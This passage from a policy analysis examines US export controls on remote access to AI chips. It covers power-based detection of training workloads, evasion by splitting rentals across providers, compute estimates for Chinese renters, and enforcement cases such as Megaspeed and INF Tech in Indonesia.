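These readings come through software, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data.

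A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead uses a meter on the whole building's supply to look for the once-a-second rhythm of training. The method needs only two readings a second. In simulated power data where one job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Detection would be much harder in a cloud building with fifty large tenants, so a provider would probably need to meter each tenant's machines separately. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

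Another approach is to test whether a customer is doing the work it declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this approach to five-second recordings of a chip's current. One of its detectors is built without any examples of model training, so it doesn't depend on a catalogue of every way to train a model. This approach would suit a cloud provider, which can require a declaration in the contract and investigate when the measurements don't match the declaration.

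### How far the experiments carry over to a cloud

These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips each, while a cluster at the November threshold has about 95 machines of that size. Large clusters may well be easier to classify because their chips have to exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training when it ran on several chips.

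False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the accuracy figures. Suppose 1,000 large customers say they are only running models, and 20 of them are secretly training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, one reading from each customer would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 30. A provider that automatically reported every flagged customer would be wrong about three in five of them. Repeated readings would remove many random mistakes but wouldn't help an honest customer whose ordinary work looks like training.

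The classifiers also can't make some of the distinctions in the rules. Fine-tuning updates a model's weights in the same way as training from scratch, and both experiments on real chips counted it as training. Kimpson and colleagues give fine-tuning and training from scratch overlapping rhythms in their simulation. The amount of computing is probably the best guide, since fine-tuning usually takes far less, but the provider would again have to rely on the bill to measure it.

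Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. A model produces many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well, which is training. Developers now use a lot of computing power for this, and a provider could easily mistake the long stretches of inference for a chatbot answering its users.

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a provider also has to distinguish them from other AI systems. Detecting training correctly isn't enough to tell whether the exemption applies, because a company can train and run a recommender system much as it does a language model.

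### Customers who disguise their work

A company could try to avoid being reported by disguising its training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise, such as making training resemble cryptocurrency mining, mixing it with inference, and adding idle time. They ran five rounds of tests and improved the classifier after each one. In the last round, they gave the attacker a copy of the classifier, and some tactics avoided detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After they trained the classifier on similar attacks, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of the attacks it hadn't been trained on.

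Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting disguised training that updates only a small part of the model and surrounds each update with ordinary inference. Their improved classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising a training run slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. Even with the method that slowed training least, a customer that needs 40,000 chips for an undisguised run would need about 56,000 to finish a disguised one in the same time. The customer couldn't hide the extra 16,000 chips from the provider, because they would appear on the bill.

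Kimpson and colleagues found that varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective way to hide training from their meter. This concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but they still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the irregular steps also meant that the developer needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result.

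Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the machine's operating system. But many large AI customers rent whole machines and install their own operating systems, which could let them falsify the readings. The provider would then have to rely on its power meters and network equipment. A provider that is a close partner of the AI company may also have little interest in finding anything, and Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

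### Confidential computing

Some newer chips, including the H100, can run a customer's work inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of the system whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing.

Confidential computing affects reporting less than one might expect, because the provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, and can still measure their power use and network traffic. It can no longer inspect the customer's program or data, but providers generally promise not to do that anyway. It may also lose some detailed chip readings, because these can leak secrets.

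The same technology could eventually give the provider more reliable information. A chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, so a customer could prove a fact without revealing its model or data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that hardware-backed measurements would also give more confidence that a report came from the right chips. A retailer might prove this way that it runs a recommender system, but someone would first have to define which programs count as recommender systems.

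Such proofs may need several parties to cooperate. The *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the owner of the input data, and the service provider. A customer that runs someone else's model may not be free to disclose anything about it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not yet fully tested these methods in commercial use.

### Rentals split between accounts and providers

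The most practical way to avoid a reporting threshold may be to split the rental among several providers without changing the training itself. An AI developer could train for a month with one provider, download the partly trained model and continue with another. It could also use several providers at once and periodically combine their results. Some bank customers have used a similar tactic, called structuring, in which they make several smaller deposits because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day.

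Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add the pieces together:

1. Each provider flags jobs that exceed a fairly low limit on total operations, speed, or the rate at which the machines exchange data.
2. The provider reports large jobs, with an identifier for the customer, to other providers or a central body.
3. For each customer, somebody adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
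4. If the combined operations or speed exceed the legal threshold, an inspector investigates.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the proposal is to flag individual jobs at 10^24, which is about 1,000 H100s running for a month at 40 per cent utilisation. The central body would therefore receive many more entries than there are frontier training runs. The speed limit would be low enough that a customer below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s. It resembles the capacity threshold in the November rule, but would apply to a customer's total across providers.

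Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and did not test the method on real cloud records. They assume that sharing information would be fairly easy because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training. This looks weak, since a customer that splits its work among providers doesn't need one that could host all of it. Many smaller companies can supply 700 chips, and a register limited to the largest providers would miss them.

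Splitting a run between sites is technically harder because the parts must exchange updates to the model. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, developers cut this traffic about 500-fold, but they used only four servers of eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if developers learned to train large models with almost no communication between sites. A customer that uses providers one after another would also be harder to detect, because it needs to move the model only when it switches provider.

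Resellers cause a similar problem within a single provider. The American provider in the earlier example may see one large account belonging to the Japanese reseller, whether that account has one user or fifty. Network traffic can help the provider tell the difference, because machines working on the same job exchange data. If 5,000 chips communicate constantly as one group, a single user probably has them all, and the provider can ask the reseller who it is.

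A central register would help with customers that use several providers under one name. It would need to record the chip type, the number of chips, the dates and a customer identifier that all providers use. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers to protect their privacy, but if each provider assigned its own, nobody could match a customer's entries across providers. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other, which is an argument for a government body to run the register.

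The register would still depend on the ownership checks. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that many apparently separate customers may be working for one organisation. If a Beijing company rented 700 chips through each of ten shell companies, the register would list ten modest rentals by seemingly unrelated customers. Officials could add them together only if at least some of the providers had traced the owners correctly.

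## Which providers and customers would be reached

The six users below differ in who owns them, where their chips are and whether they rent chips. The table treats the 2024 proposal as if Commerce had adopted it with the interim threshold, and the Cloud Security Act as if Congress had passed it. All the GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) are H200s. The Chinese retailer rents 2,000 of them in Malaysia. A question mark means the outcome is uncertain.

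| User | 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule | Cloud Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German university renting 64 GPUs | Identity check (?) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Brazilian start-up calling a model through an API | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company, 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia | Identity check if the capacity comes from an American provider | Not reached | Licence needed | American provider may report misuse (?) |
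| Same subsidiary, 2,000 GPUs in the United States | Identity check | Not reached | Not reached | Provider may report misuse (?) |
| Chinese retailer running product recommendations | Identity check if the capacity comes from an American provider | Not reached | Exempt (?) | American provider may report misuse (?) |
| Gulf cloud company reselling to unknown customers | Named to Commerce, and must check its customers, if it resells American capacity | Not reached | Licence needed if Chinese companies use enough of it (?) | American supplier may report misuse (?) |

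None of the six would trigger a training report. Even at their theoretical maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 2,000 H200s would take nearly ten months to perform 10^26 operations, and they have only 4 per cent of the speed that the interim test also required. The university's 64 would take 25 years. Under the 2024 proposal, the providers would therefore keep the customers' names on file and give them to Commerce only if asked. Of the four measures, only the November rule is likely to result in an official seeing the Singapore subsidiary's name, and only if somebody applies for the licence.

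### Why each user gets its result

An American provider would have to check the identity of a European public university, however few GPUs it rented, because the university is foreign. Nobody owns a quarter of a public university, so the provider would have to record someone with "substantial control", perhaps the university's president. The requirement might not apply if the university signs with a European subsidiary, as European customers of the big American clouds often do, because Commerce left foreign subsidiaries out of the proposal. But if the subsidiary sells its American parent's capacity, Commerce might treat it as a foreign reseller, and the parent would then have to make the subsidiary run the same check.

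The Brazilian start-up uses an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send text to a model and get an answer. It can't install anything on the provider's machines, so it isn't an IaaS customer. If those machines are in Brazil, the November rule requires a licence or reports for the chips, but neither has to mention the start-up.

The Singapore subsidiary's 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the November threshold. Its provider needs a licence, whether American, Malaysian or Japanese. No licence would be needed if the subsidiary ran the same job in Virginia.

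Whether the exemption covers the retailer depends on what counts as a recommender system. A program that ranks shoes clearly qualifies, but a shopping assistant that chats with customers and suggests shoes might not, particularly if it runs on a general-purpose language model. The exemption also applies only to the new control on data centres. A Malaysian provider can rent the retailer 2,000 H200s for recommendations without a licence for the rental, but a supplier still needs a licence to sell the retailer a single H200 for the same work.

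The January rule reaches none of these users because it covers only chips shipped to China and Macau. If the retailer rented its H200s from a cloud company in Shanghai, it would belong on the list of remote users, since the rule has no exemption for recommendations. But the lists may have covered few working chips so far. Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that China had received no H200s as of April.

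If the Gulf company resells capacity on an American provider's machines, the 2024 proposal would require that provider to identify the company to the Commerce Department and make the company check its own customers. If the company owns the machines, the proposal would not apply to it.

The November rule, by contrast, applies to American chips abroad, so it covers machines that the Gulf company owns in the Gulf but not capacity that it resells from Virginia. If the company owns 5,000 H200s in one data centre, Chinese companies would need to use about 15 per cent of them to exceed the threshold, and it is unclear whether BIS would add different companies' shares together. The Gulf company can't know whether it has passed 15 per cent without asking who its customers are. Its chip supplier can't safely ignore the question either, because BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

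BIS can also ask about users earlier, before the chips are shipped. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored licence requirements for sending advanced chips to several groups of countries, including Country Group D:4, which contains Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf company's supplier therefore needs a licence to ship the chips, whoever will use them, and BIS can make information about the users a condition of approval.

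The Cloud Security Act would not require reports on any customer. Its sponsors wanted to stop foreign adversaries from renting from "U.S.-based cloud providers", according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), so a Malaysian provider with its own machines seems to fall outside the bill. The bill also depends on suspected misuse, a test that is hard to apply to the subsidiary in Virginia because renting 2,000 GPUs there breaks no export rule and the provider may have no reason to suspect other misuse.

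### Renting chips or calling a hosted model

The 2024 proposal would treat the Brazilian start-up the same way if it were Chinese, because it still wouldn't be an IaaS customer. BIS was similarly lenient in its 2014 opinion about software that foreigners use on a server without downloading it.

Many services fall somewhere between a bare machine and a chatbot:

- On a managed platform, the customer uploads a program and the provider chooses the machines. The customer is still running its own software, so the 2024 proposal probably covers it.
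- A customer may upload its own model's weights and have the provider run them. It has chosen the model but not the program that runs it, so this case is uncertain.
- In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains its own model on them. This looks like an API to the customer, although somebody is training a model on its behalf.

The November rule makes the boundary less clear because it covers indirect access to computing power and doesn't use the term IaaS to define the service. A Chinese company that bought enough API calls to keep 800 H200s in Singapore busy would arguably be getting that much computing power indirectly. The provider would reply that it sells model outputs and doesn't assign particular chips to any one customer. The provider probably has the better argument, given how BIS has treated hosted software, but BIS could reasonably disagree.

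Few customers would be large enough for this to matter. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 758 H200s at 40 per cent utilisation could process about 4 million tokens a second with a model of 70 billion parameters. The real figure would probably be lower, because chips are often less efficient at generating text than at training. A start-up with a few thousand users would need far less capacity.

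Reports that cover chip rentals but not hosted models would miss what Feith calls distillation attacks, in which a company systematically queries a powerful model and uses the answers to train a competing one. The company copying the model needn't rent the chips that run the original. Feith says Chinese labs carry out these attacks at scale, and he supports a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, to identify the foreign companies responsible and share information about them with the owners of American models.

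### Large American clouds, small clouds and resellers

The 2024 proposal would apply to a ten-person American GPU cloud as well as to Amazon, but not to a much larger Norwegian company that owns its machines and gets no capacity from American suppliers. The November rule can reach the Norwegian company through its American chips if the company serves large Chinese customers.

A provider's size matters more under the November rule. A cloud provider with fewer than 758 H200s can't exceed the threshold, even if it rents all of them to a company in Beijing, unless its machines are part of a larger linked system. Small providers can therefore ignore the rule's data-centre test until they grow, though they may still need licences to bring chips into Malaysia or the Gulf.

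A large American cloud provider can exceed the threshold with a tiny fraction of its machines. It is also much better able to identify its customers. However, its biggest accounts may belong to resellers, in which case it has the same difficulty as the Gulf company's supplier.

### The same rental inside and outside the United States

A supplier needs no licence under the November rule to deliver chips from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Virginia, because the delivery is an import. BIS sometimes describes the rule as covering data centres "wherever located", which could suggest otherwise.

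The exemption for Virginia is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a model trained there is as capable as one trained in Malaysia, and the Chinese company can download it from either place. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He overstated this, since a provider can cut off a remote customer. But a provider in Malaysia can do so too, and rentals there now require a licence.

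The best argument for treating American data centres more leniently is that the US government can watch them more easily. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which believes Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can collect more intelligence inside the United States. An American provider is also easier to subpoena than a Malaysian one. But officials would still have to identify the customer first, and the November rule gives large Chinese customers a new reason to rent in the United States.

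Rogelberg also mentions Chinese companies that get access by building campuses in the United States through subsidiaries. A check on cloud customers would miss a subsidiary that uses its own machines, because no cloud provider is involved.

### Nationality, location and ultimate parent

Under the 2024 proposal, the treatment of individuals depends mostly on whether they count as American. A Chinese student and a German student in Munich would go through the same check if each rented a GPU from an American provider. If they used 64 GPUs that their university rented from the provider, the provider would check only the university. Neither student would count as a Chinese company under the November rule.

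The January rule's list also depends on location. The Shanghai office of a French company belongs on the list if it plans to rent H200s in China. But the same office could rent 2,000 of them in Malaysia without a licence for the rental, because the November rule is based on where the parent company is, which is Paris.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware is legally American. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would still have to check it if any of its beneficial owners were foreign. Under the November rule, it counts as Chinese because its parent is, but this matters only if it rents chips abroad. By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, would not normally count as the ultimate parent of TikTok's US business, because it owns only 19.9 per cent of it.

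The ultimate parent is the best of these tests for a rule aimed at Chinese companies, because an engineer can connect from anywhere and a company can quickly register a foreign subsidiary. It is also the hardest to check. A rule based on location would be easier to administer but would miss the Singapore subsidiary, whose staff may all work in Singapore.

### How many customers, and how much computing

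Commerce's cost estimate implies that the 2024 proposal would lead to between about 2,000 and 1.8 million new identity checks a year. Nobody has published a count of the Chinese companies that rent enough chips abroad to exceed the November threshold. There are probably not very many, but the amount of computing they rent could be enormous.

The most detailed recent estimates come from a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, co-authored by Konstantin Pilz. According to Rogelberg, the center estimates that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips is to chips located in the United States, where the November rule doesn't apply. The center attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American clouds by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

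Even 10,000 such chips would be about 30 times the November threshold, and 60,000 would be about 180 times. If ByteDance had all 60,000 in one building and trained models on them at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven days. The 2024 training report was designed for customers of this size. No rule in force requires ByteDance's American providers to tell the government about it. However, some of the chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI labs, since ByteDance still has its stake in TikTok's US business.

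These figures also allow a rough estimate of the total. If ByteDance's 60,000 chips make up the whole 13 per cent American share, the total is about 460,000. If they make up only slightly more than half of that share, the total is about 920,000. The uncertainty about ByteDance's number of chips makes the range much wider. With 10,000 chips the first calculation gives about 77,000, and with 200,000 it gives about 1.5 million.

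For comparison, Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so if the low estimate is right, ByteDance alone may be renting about as much computing power in the United States as Huawei will produce that year.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Rogelberg also cites, expects China's largest cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. It published this forecast after the November rule, so it doesn't seem to expect the rule to end the business. It also expects Chinese investment in the use of American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, because even $10 billion would be about $167,000 per chip, well above the price of one. SemiAnalysis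 may be counting multi-year contracts or more companies, or the central estimate for ByteDance may be too low.

### The 60 per cent figure

A widely quoted estimate says remote access could increase China's supply of advanced computing by about 60 per cent. The figure's origin is unclear, but Hamamoto reports several caveats from its author that people usually leave out:

- The 60 per cent is the bottom of a range that spans more than a factor of ten. The top must therefore be above 600 per cent.
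- Changing one assumption about American licensing policy raises the estimate to "roughly four times". This could mean four times the 60 per cent, or four times China's supply without remote access.
- Nobody knows the true figure, including the US government.

Licensing policy presumably matters because it affects how many chips China can buy. If China can buy very few, the same number of rented chips makes a much larger percentage difference. The 60 per cent figure is therefore partly a forecast of what Washington will approve, and it could change even if Chinese companies rent the same number of chips.

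A rough check suggests that 60 per cent is at least plausible. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median was about 660,000, or a third of China's total computing, so the total would be about 2 million. Measured by TPP, 460,000 Blackwell chips equal a little over 1 million H100s, or about half of that total. But this check compares rentals at the end of 2026 with a total from a year earlier, and the total may already include some rented chips.

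Estimates of remote access may also mix rented chips with chips that Chinese companies own abroad. Feith says a gap in the rules apparently let Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere buy servers with Blackwell chips for months before BIS issued its guidance in May 2026. An engineer in Beijing can use those servers remotely, but there may be no cloud provider to check or report the user.

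When BIS announced the November rule, it did not say how much computing restricted users rent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Licence applications could give BIS a partial count of large rentals abroad by February 2027, but they would not include ByteDance's chips in the United States.

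## What is known about enforcement

There has been little time for anyone to break the new rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Before the rule, the industry generally treated renting out chips as lawful. Most of what is known about enforcement therefore comes from cases about who bought hardware, where it went and whether anyone lied about it.

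The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a rare count of these cases in a joint statement on 16 November. They said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They mentioned no cases about remote access. Licence decisions are harder to follow because export law normally keeps applications confidential, so BIS could already have approved or refused a rental under the new rule without the public knowing.

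The departments also said export penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but did not say how they measured the increase. If they compared total penalties, the new total must be above $5.4 billion, because one company, the hard-drive maker Seagate, agreed to pay BIS $300 million in 2023.

### Fines, blacklists and cutting off the supply of chips

The maximum civil penalty for violating the EAR is $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A provider that rented 800 H200s to a Beijing company for $15 million without the required licence could owe up to $30 million. A wilful violation carries the same criminal penalties as under the 2024 proposal, including up to 20 years in prison.

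BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a Malaysian data centre with no American assets. It can do more damage by cutting off the data centre's supply of chips with a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American items and bars everyone else from helping it get them. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing if it believes a violation is imminent.

The Entity List has a similar effect, and BIS can add a company to it without proving a violation. BIS needs only specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company poses a significant risk. But a listing doesn't disable the chips a company already has. It restricts the supply of items, and BIS has held since 2009 that renting out computing power does not supply an item. A listed company might therefore still be able to rent chips in Virginia, unless another control or sanction applied.

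The November rule threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and extra licence requirements. BIS might also downgrade their status in the export control system, put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS can tighten export licensing itself, but import restrictions would need a different legal power. BIS did not define "tolerate", which matters a great deal to a country like Singapore, whose government openly says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

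### On-site checks and the size of BIS

BIS sends officers abroad to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. These checks work fairly well against smuggling, because an officer can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. They work badly against remote access, because a machine in Malaysia stays at its recorded location when an engineer in Shenzhen logs in to it. To identify the engineer's employer, the officer would need the data centre's contracts, ownership files and connection logs, and would have no power to seize them in a foreign country.

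BIS is also small. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. It had fewer than 600 employees, who also deal with exports of aircraft parts, chemicals and much else. About a dozen of its export control officers were posted abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS may have used the 2026 increase to add officers.

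Nobody seems to have a good count of the data centres these officers would have to watch. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 hyperscale data centres (the very large ones that the biggest internet companies use) at the end of 2024. A little over half of their capacity was in the United States, which leaves several hundred sites elsewhere. Many smaller sites could also exceed the November threshold. About 95 servers with eight H200s each would reach it, and at roughly 10 kilowatts per server they would need about one megawatt before cooling, which is modest for a commercial data centre. An officer who inspected two sites every week would cover about a hundred in a year.

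BIS therefore has to choose its targets well. The monthly reports from American companies in the five higher-risk countries could help, but a Chinese-owned company trying to get round the rule is unlikely to file one.

BIS publicly attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so its own commitment to the rule is also unclear. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, and left open how much new licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

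### Megaspeed

The best-documented case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. By November 2026, the investigation was about two years old.

According to the two US departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

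Singapore was running its own investigation into companies that had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singapore began investigating in February 2025 but learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, the day of the inspection. The US departments called the inspection an "enforcement action", while the ministry described it as a voluntary check.

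The two governments also had trouble sharing evidence. Singapore's police wanted information from Supermicro, an American server supplier, but the ministry said the company's cooperation was limited. The police asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but the ministry said they had received little as of November 2026. If two friendly governments find it this hard to trace servers, which have serial numbers and shipping records, they will probably find it harder to trace a customer's logins.

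BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List in late November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would start to (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026), but did not say that anyone had proved diversion. American companies, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026), and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial.

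Much of what people say about the case is still only alleged:

| Claim | What is on the record |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to another country | Singapore is still investigating |
| Megaspeed broke US export law | The US criminal investigation continues; Bot Mutiny found no report of charges by 24 November |
| Alice Huang committed offences over false declarations about servers | Singapore's police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role |
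| US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre | A press report, repeated in a senator's letter |
| Apex, a listed company that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary, diverted chips | BIS cited only a risk; Alibaba says Apex never did so |

Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

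Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends on who owned it and what it did with the chips. Moving them to China without a licence would have been illegal. Even buying them would have required a licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, and Senator Tom Cotton (2025), relying on press reports, described the company as a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned firm. But if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned and only rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, it was probably acting lawfully at the time. BIS might have learned which of these cases it was dealing with from a report on Megaspeed's remote users, but only if Megaspeed had filled it in honestly.

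The case also shows how long it can take to add a company to the Entity List. Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, apparently unaware that the department had been doing so since the previous year. The listing came 17 months after the inspection, whereas Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for its records. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted the listing for months. Those three departments, Commerce and Energy sit on the committee that adds companies by majority vote, though the Treasury takes part only in some cases. If Bessent is right, lack of support probably did not cause the delay.

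Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies in its wider investigation of server purchases. The offences include fraud by false representation and carry up to 20 years in prison. The headline of the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) puts the assets seized or frozen at more than $56 million, presumably in Singapore dollars. Although these are only charges, they suggest how a reporting rule could work in a country that doesn't enforce American export controls. If a customer signs a false statement about who will use the chips, local prosecutors may be able to charge it with fraud.

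### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal described a much purer case of remote access in November 2025. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. The racks were for a data centre in Jakarta, and the customer for their computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

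Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so INF Tech would have had access to about 2,300 of them. The Journal described this as a way around the export controls, not a breach. No chip had to go to China, and Indosat, which bought the hardware, was not Chinese. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US rules.

The same arrangement would need a licence today. The chips have a TPP of about 36,000 each, or about 83 million in total, which is nearly seven times the November threshold. If Indosat was already providing that much computing power to INF Tech when the rule took effect, it needs a licence by 17 February to continue. A new shipment to Indosat would need a licence anyway, because Indonesia is one of the five higher-risk countries.

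Journalists made this arrangement public. No rule at the time required a routine report to BIS that would have named INF Tech.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad

Before BIS regulated renting, it had to clear up confusion about the 2023 licence requirement for selling chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. In January 2025, BIS moved that requirement for some chips into a section of the EAR that it was rewriting for the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce that rule, but did not formally repeal it. Some exporters could reasonably wonder whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

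In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said it had not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, explains that the pause covered only the newer requirements, which depended on the destination country. An exporter that sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 may therefore have broken the law without realising it.

BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR. It did not extend this relief to exporters, and directed them to the EAR's procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig thinks this may signal tougher enforcement. Exporters who report their own violations usually receive a smaller penalty. BIS normally has five years to bring a case, so it could pursue a sale from late 2025 until late 2030.

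In such a case, the text of the 2023 rule would support BIS. An exporter would reply that BIS had announced a pause, left the wording in a rule it had promised not to enforce, and waited a year to explain the difference. That is a good argument for a smaller fine, though it may not be a complete defence.

### Were the old rentals legal?

The same uncertainty affects data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. In the new rule, BIS commented on the legal status of these earlier deployments, but Morrison Foerster considers those statements open to challenge. The issue is whether BIS created a new requirement or spelled out one that already existed.

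The data centres have a strong case that there was a gap, because BIS left its 2009 and 2014 opinions in place even after it publicly raised concerns about Chinese use of cloud services. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the November rule, which implies that the existing controls did not already cover the conduct.

BIS can point out that its opinions dealt with particular facts. It also warned in May 2025 that providers could need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Some rentals also closely resemble purchases. If a Shanghai company leases a whole cluster for the life of the chips, chooses the hardware and sends its own engineers to run it, BIS could argue that the company, not the data centre, was the real recipient from the start. The 2023 rule would then have required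 a licence.

The data centres probably have the stronger argument if the deal is an ordinary rental, while BIS probably has the stronger one if a long lease gives a Chinese company control of the machines. The answer for a particular deal would depend on its contract, so BIS would need to see contracts before it could build a case.

### The 50 per cent ownership rule has not returned

BIS also has a rule meant to stop companies on the Entity List from using their subsidiaries to avoid the restrictions. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be covered.

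BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it less than six weeks later, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without explaining why (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

Until the rule returns, BIS has to name each subsidiary. If Megaspeed set up a new company in Jakarta, the Entity List restrictions would not automatically apply to it, although a careful supplier would still treat the connection as a warning sign.

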